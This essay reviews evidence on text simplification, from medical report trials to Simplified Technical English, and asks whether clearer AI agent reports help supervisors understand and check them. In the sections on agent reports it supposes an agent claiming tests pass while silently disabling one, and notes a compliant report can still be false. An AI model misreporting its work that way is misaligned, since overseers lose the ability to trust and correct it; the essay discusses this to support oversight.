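The three questions with the largest gains were all about biomedical passages, and each simplified version explained or replaced a technical term. One passage describes a lung disease that combines emphysema with fibrosis, and the right answer to a question about what happens to the lungs mentions scarring. The original passage uses only the word "fibrosis", while the simplified version defines it as scarring. Accuracy on this question rose by 38 points. In a passage about mice and alcohol, "locomotor stimulation" became "movement", and accuracy on a question about how researchers had tested the mice rose by 28 points.

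Readers may have made some of these gains by matching words, since the answer options were in plain English too. But a reader who doesn't know that fibrosis means scarring has also missed the point of the passage.

The amount of unfamiliar vocabulary might also explain why simplification helped so little in biology and literature. One of the biology passages, from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, has long sentences but few technical terms, so a simplifier had little to explain.

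Readers report similar obstacles when they mark the hard parts of a text themselves. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) showed summaries of computer science papers to people from other scientific and technical fields. These readers most often highlighted stacked nouns, unexplained abbreviations and specialist terms. Coding agents' reports also contain all three.

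Sentence structure matters as well, and the best evidence for this comes from contracts. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor Writing, Not Specialized Concepts, Drives Processing Difficulty in Legal Language*, compared contracts with nine other kinds of English, using about 10 million words of text in all. The contracts had far more rare jargon, passive verbs, unusual capital letters and centre-embedded clauses. A centre-embedded clause interrupts the sentence around it, as in this invented example:

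- "The tenant, unless the landlord, having received notice under clause 4, objects within 30 days, may sublet the flat."

The reader has to keep "the tenant" in mind through two interruptions before finding out what the tenant may do. Separate sentences remove the interruptions and keep the conditions:

- "The tenant must first give notice under clause 4. The landlord then has 30 days to object. If the landlord does not object, the tenant may sublet the flat."

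Across two experiments, 184 participants remembered and understood less of contract excerpts with these features than of excerpts without them, and experienced readers had the same trouble. Centre-embedded clauses harmed recall more than the other features did. *Even Lawyers Do Not Like Legalese* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that lawyers also remembered and understood plain versions better, and thought them just as enforceable. Much of a contract's difficulty therefore comes from its wording, and a careful rewrite can remove that difficulty without changing the terms.

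### Summaries by models and by people

It is easy to write something more understandable than a research paper, because scientists write papers for other scientists. The plain-language summaries that many medical journals publish for the public are a harder standard to meet.

Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, took 50 biomedical abstracts that each had a plain language summary written by a person. GPT-4 then wrote six more summaries of each abstract, using six different prompts. Four prompts stressed a single quality (simplicity, coherence, informativeness or faithfulness), one stressed all four, and one stressed none. For each summary, 150 crowd workers without medical training answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's purpose, methods and results.

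Readers rated the human and GPT-4 summaries about equally, and readability formulas scored the GPT-4 summaries as easier. But readers answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human-written summaries. The paper shows these scores only in a chart, so the exact size of the difference is unclear. When readers wrote down what they remembered, they did about equally well with both kinds of summary. Readers gave the lowest simplicity ratings of all to the summaries GPT-4 wrote when asked for simplicity.

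This result is compatible with Google's, because a model's version can be easier to understand than an expert's original and still be harder than a summary written for the public by someone who knows the study. Guo and colleagues could not identify what made the human summaries better. One clue is that readers scored higher on summaries they thought gave enough background. Adding background makes a text longer and earns it no credit in readability formulas.

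Whether people or models write more clearly isn't settled, however. Neuroscience News describes an experiment by Markowitz, also with GPT-4, in which the public understood AI summaries better than human-written ones. The result may depend on how well the people in the comparison wrote.

*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model and let readers ask questions first. Fifty people without medical training read three summaries by experts at Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. For three other reviews, they asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions and then read a summary that took those questions into account. Their average comprehension score was 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personalised ones (95% confidence interval for the difference 0.21 to 1.39), though 13 of the 50 did worse with the personalised summaries. Everyone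 read the expert summaries first, so practice may account for some of the gain. The conversation itself may also have taught people something, whatever the summary contained.

Chan and colleagues found no correlation between how highly people rated a summary and how much of it they understood. Guo and colleagues found only a weak one. So a supervisor's impression that a report was clear is poor evidence that she understood it.

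### Patients and medical reports

Patients in many countries can now open their scan results online, sometimes before speaking to a doctor. Researchers have therefore run several trials of simplified medical reports.

*Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* (Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 576 patients at a hospital department in Mainz, Germany. Each patient read one report, either a doctor's original or ChatGPT's simplified version, and answered five questions. The reports covered an MRI scan, a CT scan, an operation, a tissue sample and a hospital discharge. Patients who read the originals answered 62.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.2% for those who read the simplified versions. This gain, an average of one more correct answer per patient, is far larger than the one Google found.

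The patients were reading about someone else's illness, and the trial used only one report of each type. The researchers generated ten simplified versions of each report, compared them with a checklist of the original's contents, found nothing missing from any of them, and chose one to use. The trial therefore shows the effect of simplifications that researchers had checked, not the unchecked ones patients get when they paste a report into a chatbot at home.

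Simplification helped much less in a trial with well-educated readers. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, gave 803 paid online participants either a brain scan report or a ChatGPT version of it. About 82% had a university degree. The average score was 5.61 out of 7 with the original report and 5.78 with the ChatGPT version, a gain of about one correct answer for every six readers. These readers already understood about 80% of the original report, so there was little room for improvement.

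The evidence is mixed on whether simplified reports calm people down. Alarifi and colleagues measured almost the same anxiety in both groups, and people who understood more of the report were slightly more anxious. RSNA's *Using AI Could Help Patients Understand Radiology Reports* describes a larger experiment with 1,815 online volunteers, in which AI summaries improved comprehension and lowered anxiety. The effect probably depends on what the report says, since a clearer report may reassure someone with a harmless finding and alarm someone with a serious one.

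Patients report understanding simplified radiology reports much better than the originals. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 38 studies. On a five-point scale, patients and other lay readers rated their understanding at 2.16 on average for the original reports and 4.04 for the simplified ones. In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, 26% of patients felt confident that they understood the originals, and 98% felt confident that they understood the summaries. No trial that tested comprehension found a gain nearly that large. People may have been comparing how the two texts felt to read, or the tests may have missed some of the gain.

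Even so, saving readers effort is a benefit. ReachMD's *AI Revolutionizes Patient Understanding of CT Reports* (2025) reports that simplified CT reports cut average reading time from seven minutes to two in a trial with 200 cancer patients in Munich. The ASCO Post notes that the trial was neither blinded nor fully randomised.

### What a simpler text can lose

One passage in Google's trial shows how a simplification can go wrong without anyone noticing. It concerns CAR T-cell therapy, which uses a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer. The therapy needs particular proteins on the surface of the cancer cells, and many solid tumours (cancers that grow as a lump in an organ) don't have them.

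| Version | What the passage claims |
|---|---|
| Original | Solid tumours "show a 9% overall response rate". |
| Simplified | The therapy has "only a 9% success rate overall". |

The original figure applies only to solid tumours. "Overall response rate" is a fixed term in cancer research for the share of patients whose cancer shrinks by a set amount or disappears. The simplified version uses "overall" outside that term, so the 9% seems to cover every use of the therapy. A patient with leukaemia, a blood cancer to which the figure doesn't apply, could conclude that the treatment nearly always fails.

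Neither of the two questions on this passage covers the figure, so a participant could answer both correctly and still have a false belief about the treatment. The loop that produced the prompt would deduct 0.1 points for this kind of error if the grading model classed it as a lost detail. The loss was unnecessary, because a sentence like "In solid tumours, only 9% of patients respond" is just as easy to read.

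Im and Färber found smaller shifts of the same kind in scientific summaries. Readers said GPT-4o-mini's version was easier to understand in 73 of 92 comparisons, but the researchers didn't test whether they understood it better. In one summary, "an arbitrary threshold" became "a chosen limit", which loses the warning that nobody had a strong reason for picking that number. In another, an accuracy of 86.6%, given without comment, became a judgement that the model "performed quite well". Computer scientists who edited the simplified summaries restored some of the technical terms, and their versions scored as almost one school grade harder to read (13.0 against 12.1).

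Simplifying an explanation can also remove the signs that something is missing. In *Simplifications are Absolutists*, Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025) asked five models to define words with several meanings, such as "bat". They asked each model for an ordinary definition, a definition in simple language and an explanation as if to a five-year-old. They counted a response as complete if it covered every meaning, mentioned that there were others, or asked which one the user meant.

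| Model | Ordinary | Simple language | For a five-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B A3B | 84% | 44% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80% | 37% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 31% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 22% | 1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 69% | 25% | 2% |

A five-year-old may well be better off with only one meaning. But adults ask for simple language too, and most of the simple definitions included no sign that they left out other meanings.

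Ellinger and colleagues recovered part of the loss by reminding the models that some words have more than one meaning. The reminder improved Llama 4 Maverick's simple definitions by 39 percentage points, but it made GPT-4o mini's ordinary definitions worse by 17 points, so it isn't dependable. It also works only if the user already knows what kind of information is likely to be left out. For example, someone who reads about a 9% success rate has no reason to ask which patients it applies to.

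When models simplify a text, they add information as well as remove it. *FactPICO* (2024) found that simpler summaries of medical trials were less factual, and that GPT-4 and Llama-2 added more false information than Alpaca, an earlier and less fluent model. Those models are now old, but Chan and colleagues saw a related problem with GPT-5.2. An automated check found support in medical papers for 64% of the explanations it added when writing for a general reader, and for 51% when it also had a profile of the reader. The check looked at only five excerpts per claim, so many of the explanations without support may be true. The fibrosis example suggests that added explanations help readers most, but nobody can check them against the original text.

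Alabed and colleagues found an error rate of 7.2% in simplified radiology reports. The rate of clinically significant errors was 0.9%, though only two studies measured it.

### Who gains most, and does this apply to AI explanations?

Simplification seems to help most when a text contains many terms that the reader doesn't know. In Google's trial, it helped far more with biomedical papers than with any other subject, and scores tended to rise most on the questions that people found hardest with the original text. Some of that second pattern is inevitable, because questions that score low partly by chance tend to score higher when tested again. *AI Summaries Clarify Lung Screening Results* reports the greatest benefits among people who rated their own English and health literacy as low. The small gain among the graduates in the brain scan trial is also consistent with this pattern. Chan and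 colleagues found no effect of education or health literacy on the gain, but a sample of 50 could easily be too small to detect one.

An agent's report can be as dense as a biomedical abstract, and its readers may know as little of the vocabulary. In the refund example, a product manager who doesn't know what it means to "quarantine" a test is like a patient who doesn't know what fibrosis is, and a few words of explanation would probably help her about as much. An experienced programmer would gain less, having already learned the term. Most of these trials excluded people with training in the subject, so they offer little evidence about expert supervisors.

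An agent's report is also harder to simplify, because it can contain phrases like "3-submission backtest budget" that have no standard definition, unlike "fibrosis", which any capable model has seen defined many times. A second model that simplifies the report without seeing the agent's work has to guess what such a phrase means, and its guess will read as smoothly as a correct explanation. It would help to give the second model the whole transcript, or to have the agent write plainly in the first place, since the agent has access to what it did.

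Checking an agent's report for lost conditions is also harder. The Mainz researchers could compare each simplified report with the doctor's version, line by line. An agent's report often has no fuller original, only a long record of commands and changed files. If the agent writes "The refund tests pass" and leaves out that it switched one off, the supervisor has no other report to compare it with.

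These experiments mainly measured whether readers could find and remember what a text contained. The researchers meant the texts to be accurate, and none planted a false claim to see whether readers would notice it. But a supervisor who reads "All 40 tests pass" has to notice if that claim is false.

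## What do controlled languages and plain-language standards require, and do they work?

The simplified texts in those trials followed no fixed rules. Researchers mostly just asked a model for something that a layperson could read. Technical writers have a stricter method, in which rules set in advance the words and constructions they may use. This method is appealing for supervising AI because a model can follow such rules without much information about its reader, and software can check some of them.

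### Controlled languages and plain language

A controlled language is a natural language with fixed limits on its grammar and vocabulary. Some controlled languages are for people to read, and others let a computer work out exactly what each sentence means. Attempto Controlled English is one of those made for computers. A program translates its sentences into formal logic, so "Every refund uses a form" becomes

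∀x (refund(x) → ∃y (form(y) ∧ uses(x, y)))

In Attempto, "Every refund uses a form" means that each refund uses some form, possibly a different one each time. In ordinary English, the sentence could also mean that all refunds share a single form. Attempto's grammar allows only the first interpretation, so a program can search a set of such sentences for contradictions or answer questions from them.

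Simplified Technical English (STE), the controlled English defined by the standard ASD-STE100, is designed for human readers. Its rules exclude many ambiguous words and constructions, but its sentences have no official translation into logic, and readers still have to interpret them.

The international plain-language standard, ISO 24495-1 (2023), calls for writers to find out who their readers are and recommends testing the text on them. It has no list of permitted words, so a plain text for nurses may use terms that a plain text for patients has to avoid.

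| | Attempto Controlled English | STE | Plain language (ISO 24495-1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made for | Computer analysis | Readers of technical documents | Whoever needs the text |
| What it fixes | A grammar that gives each sentence one logical form | 53 writing rules and about 900 general words | Principles, with no word list |
| A text meets the standard if | A program can translate it | It obeys the rules | Its readers can use it |

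Plain-language standards give much of the same practical advice as STE. The Australian Government Style Manual's *Sentences* recommends an average of 15 words per sentence and a maximum of 25, which is also STE's maximum for descriptions. In the United States, the Office of the Federal Register tells officials not to use one word for two things. For example, it changes "The tank had a 200-gallon tank for fuel" to "The tank had a 200-gallon fuel container." But officials can choose their own words without looking them up, as STE writers must.

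### From Basic English to aircraft manuals

The idea of a controlled language goes back to 1930, when the linguist Charles Kay Ogden published Basic English, a version of English reduced to 850 words that he hoped would serve as an international second language. In the 1970s, the tractor manufacturer Caterpillar introduced Caterpillar Fundamental English.

Aircraft manufacturers had a similar problem, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of STEMG, the group of experts that maintains the STE standard. In 1979, Boeing and Lockheed wrote their maintenance manuals in American English, Hawker Siddeley wrote in British English, and companies such as Fokker wrote in English as non-native speakers. European airlines also had to translate parts of the manuals for their mechanics. The airlines asked the manufacturers to agree on one controlled language, and a working group started work on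 it in 1983.

ASD, the European aerospace and defence association that owns Simplified Technical English (STE), dates the standard's first release to 1986. It says that 80% of the airlines that requested it came from countries where English wasn't the native language, and that misunderstood instructions can lead to accidents. The typical reader of STE was therefore a trained mechanic who knew aircraft better than English. A product manager who reads a coding agent's report may be fluent in English but know little about the subject.

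The current version, Issue 9, came out in January 2025. It added no rules, but the group revised 31 of the 53 existing rules for clarity, along with 555 dictionary entries (Zambrini, *ASD-STE100 Issue 9*).

### The rules of Simplified Technical English

STE consists of writing rules and a dictionary. The dictionary lists about 900 general words that writers may use, and about 1,200 that they may not, with suggested replacements. Most approved words have one meaning and one part of speech. In STEMG's examples, writers must use "start" instead of "begin", "commence" or "initiate". "Fall" means to move down by the force of gravity, so a temperature can't fall in STE. "About" means "concerned with", so it can't mean "approximately".

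Each row of this table applies a single rule.

| Rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Use an approved word only as its listed part of speech ("test" is a noun). | Test the system for leaks. | Do a test for leaks in the system. |
| Use an approved word only with its approved meaning ("follow" means "come after"). | Follow the safety instructions. | Obey the safety instructions. |
| Use one name for one thing. | Open the report. Send the document to the owner. | Open the report. Send the report to the owner. |
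| Put no more than three nouns together. | The payment retry queue timeout is 30 seconds. | The retry queue for payments has a timeout of 30 seconds. |
| Use simple verb forms. | The agent has been changing the settings. | The agent changed the settings. |
| Write instructions as commands. | The component must be installed. | Install the component. |
| Give one instruction per sentence. | Stop the server, copy the database and restart it. | Stop the server. Copy the database. Start the server again. |
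| Do not leave out words to save space. | Make sure tests pass. | Make sure that the tests pass. |

The examples for "test" and "follow" come from ASD's *Simplified Technical English* (2017), an earlier issue of the standard. The example about installing a component comes from STEMG, and the others are invented.

The server example shows why mechanics might want such rules. In the original sentence, "it" could mean the server or the database, and a writer who has to split the sentence must decide which. In the settings example, replacing "has been changing" with "changed" loses the suggestion that the agent may still be at work, so a careful writer would need another sentence to convey that.

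Simplified Technical English (STE) limits sentences to 20 words in instructions and 25 in descriptions. Costa's *writing-styles*, a set of instructions that lets coding agents write in STE, classifies reports as descriptions. Commands are only for procedures, so an STE report should contain none, and its paragraphs should have no more than six sentences.

STE's rules cover most of the features that Clark and colleagues counted in AI text. STE limits stacked nouns directly. Its rule on parts of speech excludes "calendar it", and its rule on approved meanings should exclude saying that a function "swallows" an error. The rule against leaving words out would require "the job that you hate" instead of "the job you hate", and short sentences leave less room between a subject and its verb. If these features make AI explanations hard to read, explanations from a model that actually followed STE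 should be easier to read.

### How technical terms get in

Nine hundred general words aren't enough to describe an engine or a payment system, so STE lets writers add "technical nouns" and "technical verbs". Costa reproduces the standard's procedure for choosing a word, which in outline is:

1. Look the word up in the dictionary. If it has the meaning and part of speech you need, use it.
2. If the dictionary lists it as unapproved, use the suggested alternative, and rebuild the sentence if necessary.
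3. If the word is missing, or has a different approved meaning, see whether it belongs to one of the 22 categories of technical noun or the four categories of technical verb.
4. If it does, add it to the project's glossary and use it. Otherwise, choose another word.

STEMG says suitable terms come from sources such as official documents, engineering drawings and company glossaries. Other rules forbid slang and jargon, and call for the shortest and clearest term available.

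The glossary is the part of STE that would help most with an agent's invented jargon. An agent would have to record a term such as "3-submission backtest budget" before using it, and a supervisor could then ask for the entry. But a model told only to "answer in STE" usually has no glossary. *Pairing with AI #2* deals with this by adding a section on project vocabulary to the STE instructions, for use with a file that describes each project.

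The standard also leaves a large gap for readers outside the trade, because it lets writers use technical nouns without explaining them. An STE document could include "fibrosis", for example, even though the largest gains in Google's trial of simplified text came from explaining or replacing terms like that one. STE mainly reduces ambiguity and does less to help with unfamiliar subject matter. A mechanic already knows what a hydraulic accumulator is, but a manager who doesn't know what a "snapshot test" is won't understand the term any better in an eight-word sentence.

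### Do readers understand STE better?

Two experiments from the 1990s tested the aerospace rules on readers. In *The Comprehensibility of Simplified English in Procedures*, Shubert and colleagues (1995) had native and non-native English speakers read aircraft maintenance procedures in either Simplified English (as STE was then called) or ordinary technical English. Simplified English improved comprehension of the more complex procedure and made information in it easier to find, but it had no clear benefit for the simpler procedure.

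*Field Evaluation of Simplified English for Aircraft Workcards* (Chervak, Drury and Ouellette, 1996) tested working aircraft mechanics on workcards, the sheets that set out a maintenance job step by step. The mechanics understood the cards better when they were written in Simplified English. The benefit was greatest for difficult cards and for mechanics who weren't native English speakers.

These results agree with the trials of simplified medical and scientific text, in which people also gained most when the original was hard for them. They matter in aviation because a significant proportion of the world's maintenance workers speak English as a second language (Wang and Friginal, 2025, *From Tradition to Innovation?*). Many people who read AI reports in English must also speak it as a second language. The experiments give little reason to expect an improvement for a programmer fluent in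 English who is reading a short, simple report.

They also compared whole texts, so they can't show which rules produced the gain. Perhaps a few rules about sentence structure account for most of it and the dictionary adds little, or the reverse. So it's hard to say what a writer loses by following only some of the rules.

The experiments also depended on people who could write STE, which is difficult. STEMG recommends that writers have advanced English (level C1 on the European scale) and know the equipment well. It says STE doesn't change a text's meaning "if correctly used", because the standard requires that expertise. A writer who doesn't understand the equipment can follow the rules and still describe it wrongly.

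Software can't fully replace the expertise either. According to *Term checker rules for ASD-STE100 issue 9*, the documentation for one checking program, the program finds contractions but not missing words. It flags every passive sentence, including those the standard allows, because it can't tell instructions from descriptions. It detects two names for one thing only if someone has already entered the unwanted name. A language model may do better on some of these checks, but STEMG's *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) says that automated STE checks vary in accuracy and recommends developing benchmarks for how well AI writes STE.

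### Karpathy's advice

Many users of coding agents have adopted Simplified Technical English without waiting for benchmarks. *Make it readable*, from the newsletter Ben's Bites, recommended a standing instruction to "always talk in ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English" and reported far better output. According to the online note *ASD-STE100 Simplified Technical English*, a package that makes Claude apply the rules to everything it writes reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum for programmers.

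Andrej Karpathy brought the idea to a much larger audience when he posted about it on X on 1 October 2026. He was a founding member of OpenAI and now works on training models at Anthropic. Search Engine Journal reports that he expects people to spend more time on oversight and understanding as models do more of the work. He wrote that models know ASD-STE100 well and that its constraints often make their explanations much more readable. Because the standard is strict, he sometimes asks for a text "80% of the way to ASD-STE100".

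Nobody has defined 80% of STE. If it meant 42 of the 53 rules, the model would still have to choose which 11 to break, and it might drop the ban on jargon before the ban on semicolons. Developers who write their own versions make that choice themselves. git.mlnp.fr's *Technical Writing*, a set of instructions for a coding agent, claims to keep the 20% of the standard that prevents most problems. One of its example sentences is "If the test fails, check the log output." STEMG gives almost the same construction, "check the lights", as an example of what STE forbids, because STE approves "check" only as a noun. The sentence is clear anyway, which supports Karpathy's view that full compliance is unnecessary. But differences like this also mean that asking for "STE" in a prompt may produce quite different kinds of English.

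STEMG says that STE is not for general-purpose writing such as international correspondence, although principles like short sentences, one topic per sentence and the active voice work elsewhere. TechScribe sells STE services, but its *ASD Simplified Technical English* says that the company's own website breaks some of the rules. For example, the site uses both "technical writer" and "technical author" so that people who search for either term can find it.

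An agent's report is closer to a maintenance manual than to a letter, since it describes a technical system and the reader may have to act on it. But a manual's writers describe settled facts about equipment they understand, while an agent reporting on unfinished work has to say what it suspects, what it hasn't tried and how sure it is. The standard is even less suited to argument and speculation, so it is a poor match for a model's reasons for a contested judgement.

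Karpathy also suggested asking the model for a diagram instead of prose, or better, an interactive web page, or better still, a short explainer video in the style of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. These formats present the model's output differently but give the reader no independent evidence that it is right.

### Three small tests on models

Isshiki (一色), who edits the Deep Insider section of the Japanese technology site @IT, tried all four of Karpathy's suggestions with FactDB as the subject. FactDB is a company knowledge base that Isshiki designed. It stores confirmed facts for a language model to cite, and each new fact must be approved before it is added.

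For the writing test, Isshiki asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to list the facts about this process, one per line. Claude listed 99. Isshiki then asked for the same content in Japanese, following STE's principles at about 80% strictness. The request named six principles: short sentences, one point per sentence, active voice, consistent terms, no more than three nouns in a row, and no more than six sentences per paragraph.

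The new version kept 95 of the 99 facts unchanged. The other four had lost only details such as file names. The average sentence shrank from 41 characters to 28, while the whole text grew by 14%. It must therefore have had about two-thirds more sentences:

1.14 × (41 ÷ 28) ≈ 1.67

Isshiki concluded that STE made the text easier to read but not shorter.

Isshiki also reports an English test with a much worse result. In August 2026, the developer Lucian Ghinda asked Claude to explain code according to ASD-STE100. The STE explanations left out 46.8% of the code-specific facts that ordinary explanations had included.

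A third test suggests that the instruction may affect more than the wording. The blog post *simple writing hurts thinking* reports a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on six tasks, such as diagnosing a cause or designing an experiment, with and without the words "Answer in ASD-STE100" in the prompt. In the three tasks for which the post gives figures, the model consulted fewer sources when told to use STE.

| Task | Sources, ordinary answer | Sources, STE answer |
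|---|---|---|
| Model benchmarking | 66 | 44 |
| Evidence and judgment | 123 | 84 |
| Adversarial system design | 97 | 26 |

GPT-5.6 Sol then compared the two answers to each task twice, once in each order, and picked the ordinary answer all 12 times. On correctness alone, it rated the ordinary answer better in eight comparisons, the STE answer better in one, and the two equal in three.

The evidence is too weak to support the post's claim that there is "no doubt" the instruction makes the model think less well. The same model wrote and judged the answers, and it may prefer longer or more detailed prose. An answer based on 44 sources also isn't necessarily worse than one based on 66. But the drop is a reason for caution, because the user asked only for a different style and seems to have got less research as well.

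### Why the tests disagree

Isshiki and Ghinda gave Claude different tasks, which can explain why it lost almost no facts in one and nearly half in the other. In Isshiki's test, Claude had just listed 99 facts and had to restate them, so the list served as a checklist. A model that has to explain code directly in STE must choose the facts and follow the rules at the same time. It can satisfy a rule about short, simple sentences by leaving out whatever is hard to say simply.

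The two requests also differed in strictness. Isshiki asked for about 80% of STE and named six principles, while Ghinda asked for the standard itself. STE's dictionary is English, so a Japanese text can't follow it. Isshiki's test covers some of the style and grammar rules, and Ghinda's may show what happens when a model also tries to use only the approved words. Isshiki thinks Karpathy's looser request may help avoid this kind of loss.

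The counts depend on what is treated as a single fact. "The function rejects expired cards and logs the attempt" could be one fact or two, and Isshiki doesn't explain how the 95 surviving facts were counted. Facts also differ in importance, which neither percentage reflects. Dropping half the facts from an explanation may help the reader if they are variable names, but may be dangerous if one of them is that a test no longer runs.

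A model asked the same question twice will give answers that differ in content, even with no instruction about style. A fair test would therefore first measure how many facts two ordinary explanations of the same code share. If they shared only 70%, much of a 46.8% loss would be normal variation. The test would also need many pieces of code and several runs for each condition.

The blog post recommends letting the model work out its answer normally and asking for a simple explanation afterwards. This suggestion follows from all three tests and is close to what Isshiki did. The user can then compare the simple version with the fuller one. It would be easy to test whether this order preserves more information, but nobody seems to have done so under otherwise equal conditions.

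None of the three tests measured whether readers understood the text. Isshiki counted facts and characters, Ghinda's figure also concerns facts, and a model judged the answers in the blog post. Of the four formats, Isshiki found the video the easiest introduction and the prose best for details, but this was the personal impression of someone who had designed the system and already knew how it worked. The flowchart had at most eight elements, so it could show the order of the steps but not most of the 99 facts. A supervisor who saw only the flowchart couldn't check the facts it left out.

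No published experiment appears to have tested whether people understand model-written STE better than a model's ordinary prose. The evidence consists of the older experiments on human-written STE, the fact counts, and reports from satisfied users. *Pairing with AI #2* called the effect on Claude Opus 5 "transformational" after a few days, and reported that the strange analogies and invented jargon had stopped. Such reports are useful evidence of how the text feels to read, but the medical trials showed that people's impressions of a text are a weak guide to how much they have understood.

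### Rewriting an agent's report

Rewriting text in Simplified Technical English (STE) can change its meaning. In *simplified technical english in my writing*, ChatGPT rewrote ten of a blogger's sentences in STE and turned the opinion that updating dependencies is good into a command, "Update the dependencies." If the same change happened in an agent's report, the supervisor might think the agent was telling her to do a job that it had only recommended in general.

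*Pairing with AI #2* gives another example, for a rule its author added to make the model put the main clause first. The original sentence begins "The behavior I deleted the comment about still holds". The rewrite opens with "The behavior still holds" and mentions the deleted comment in a short sentence at the end.

The new version splits up the sentence and is easier to follow, but it leaves out the fact that the comment was about this behavior. It also keeps the most obscure part of the original, "the spec keeps it honest", where "spec" probably means an automated test. STE's rule on approved meanings would require something like "A test makes sure that this behavior does not change."

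Here is an invented report in the dense style, again about the online shop's refunds:

> I changed the code to write to the ledger only after settlement, so partial refunds are no longer posted twice. This should also fix the legacy path, but I haven't run it. All the tests pass except one quarantined currency test, which is probably failing because it's unreliable rather than because of a real regression.

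This version follows the main STE rules and treats software words such as "function" and "disable" as technical terms:

> The refund function recorded some partial refunds two times. I changed the function. It now records a partial refund only after the bank completes the payment. I did not do a test of the old payment code. One currency test failed, and I disabled it. The other tests passed.

| Original | STE version | Result |
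|---|---|---|
| "no longer double-post" | "recorded some partial refunds two times" | Clearer: a manager can see what the fault was. |
| "Gated the ledger write on settlement" | "records a partial refund only after the bank completes the payment" | Clearer about what waits for what. Lost: the word "ledger", which tells a programmer where to look. |
| "That should fix the legacy path too" | Missing | Lost: the agent expects the change to repair the old code. |
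| "I haven't exercised it" | "I did not do a test of the old payment code" | Clearer: "exercise" has a special meaning in programming. |
| "quarantined" | "failed, and I disabled it" | Clearer: the reader learns what happened and who did it. |
| "probably flaky rather than catching a real regression" | Missing | Lost: the agent's guess that the test is unreliable and the new code is fine. |

Both of the larger losses are judgements made under uncertainty. STE doesn't require a writer to drop them, since the dictionary includes the verb "think". The report could add these sentences:

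> I think that the change also corrects the old payment code, but I did not do a test of that code. I think that the currency test is defective and that the new code is correct.

With these in place of the sentence about the old code, the report has 74 words, 80% more than the original's 41. It is much easier to understand and keeps nearly all of the content. A supervisor who asks for both STE and brevity encourages the model to leave the new sentences out.

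She may sometimes be better off without the model's guesses. "Probably flaky" could persuade her to ignore a test that had found a real fault. The shorter version doesn't explain the failure, so it might lead her to investigate. But she would be relying on the model to drop only the guesses that would have misled her.

Neither version gives her the details she would need to check it, such as the number of tests. STE doesn't require them, because its rules govern wording and leave the content to the writer. The rules also permit a false report: "I corrected the refund function. All the tests passed."

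## Does a clear explanation help readers catch the model's errors?

A manager who reads "All the tests passed" understands the sentence, but she still has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers study this kind of decision by giving people questions and a model's answers, some of which are wrong. Some participants see only the answers, while others also see the model's reasons. The researchers count how often each group accepts a wrong answer or replaces it with the right one.

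In most of these experiments, explanations made people accept more of the model's answers, including wrong ones, or made no clear difference. The main exception is an experiment with logic questions, where people who saw explanations also corrected more of the model's mistakes.

### Visual puzzles and logic questions

That experiment is the last of three in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The first two used visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one panel missing. The solver has to work out the pattern and choose the panel that completes it.

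In the first study, 27 people solved up to 16 puzzles. For each puzzle, they answered alone, then saw a model's answer, then saw an explanation, and they could change their answer after each step. The explanation was either a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the parts of the picture that most affected a model's choice.

| | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
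| After seeing the model's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After seeing the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

People became more accurate when they saw the answer, but the explanation did not improve their accuracy further. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, and only slightly. These averages combine written explanations with heatmaps, so they don't show the effect of the written ones alone. People had also answered twice before they saw any explanation, which may have made them less willing to change their minds.

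The second study avoided this problem by giving each group one kind of help from the start. A hundred people, in five groups of 20, each attempted ten hard puzzles. One group had no help and got 24.6% right. The others saw a model's answer, either alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or the probability the model gave to each option. The model was right on six of the ten puzzles. The four groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them.

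The third study used ten questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The model (ChatGPT-5) was again right on six. Eighty people were split into four groups. One group saw only the model's answer, and the other three saw the answer with either the model's probabilities, an explanation by a human expert, or an explanation by the model.

| Task and support | Right answers accepted | Error recovery | Accuracy |
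|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles: answer and probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles: answer and model's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT: answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: answer and model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Since the model was right 60% of the time, the columns fit together like this:

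accuracy = 0.6 × (right answers accepted) + 0.4 × (error recovery)

On the LSAT questions, the model's explanations raised readers' accuracy by 24 points compared with the answer alone. By this formula, 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from correcting more wrong ones. Only the group that saw the model's explanations beat the model's own score of 60%. Even so, these readers left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

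The explanations' benefit for error recovery is less certain than their benefit for accuracy, because Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test statistic for both, which looks like a copying mistake. The study also had no group working without AI, so it can't show how many of these questions people would have got right by themselves.

On the puzzles, the explanation group and the probability group were about equally accurate, but the explanation group corrected fewer errors. Each group made only 80 decisions about wrong answers, and the explanation group made 13 corrections while the probability group made 30. The difference was not quite significant (p = .055). The two groups also saw answers from different models. Claude wrote the explanations, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a neural network for this kind of puzzle, whose mistakes may have been easier to spot.

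### Why the probabilities helped on only one task

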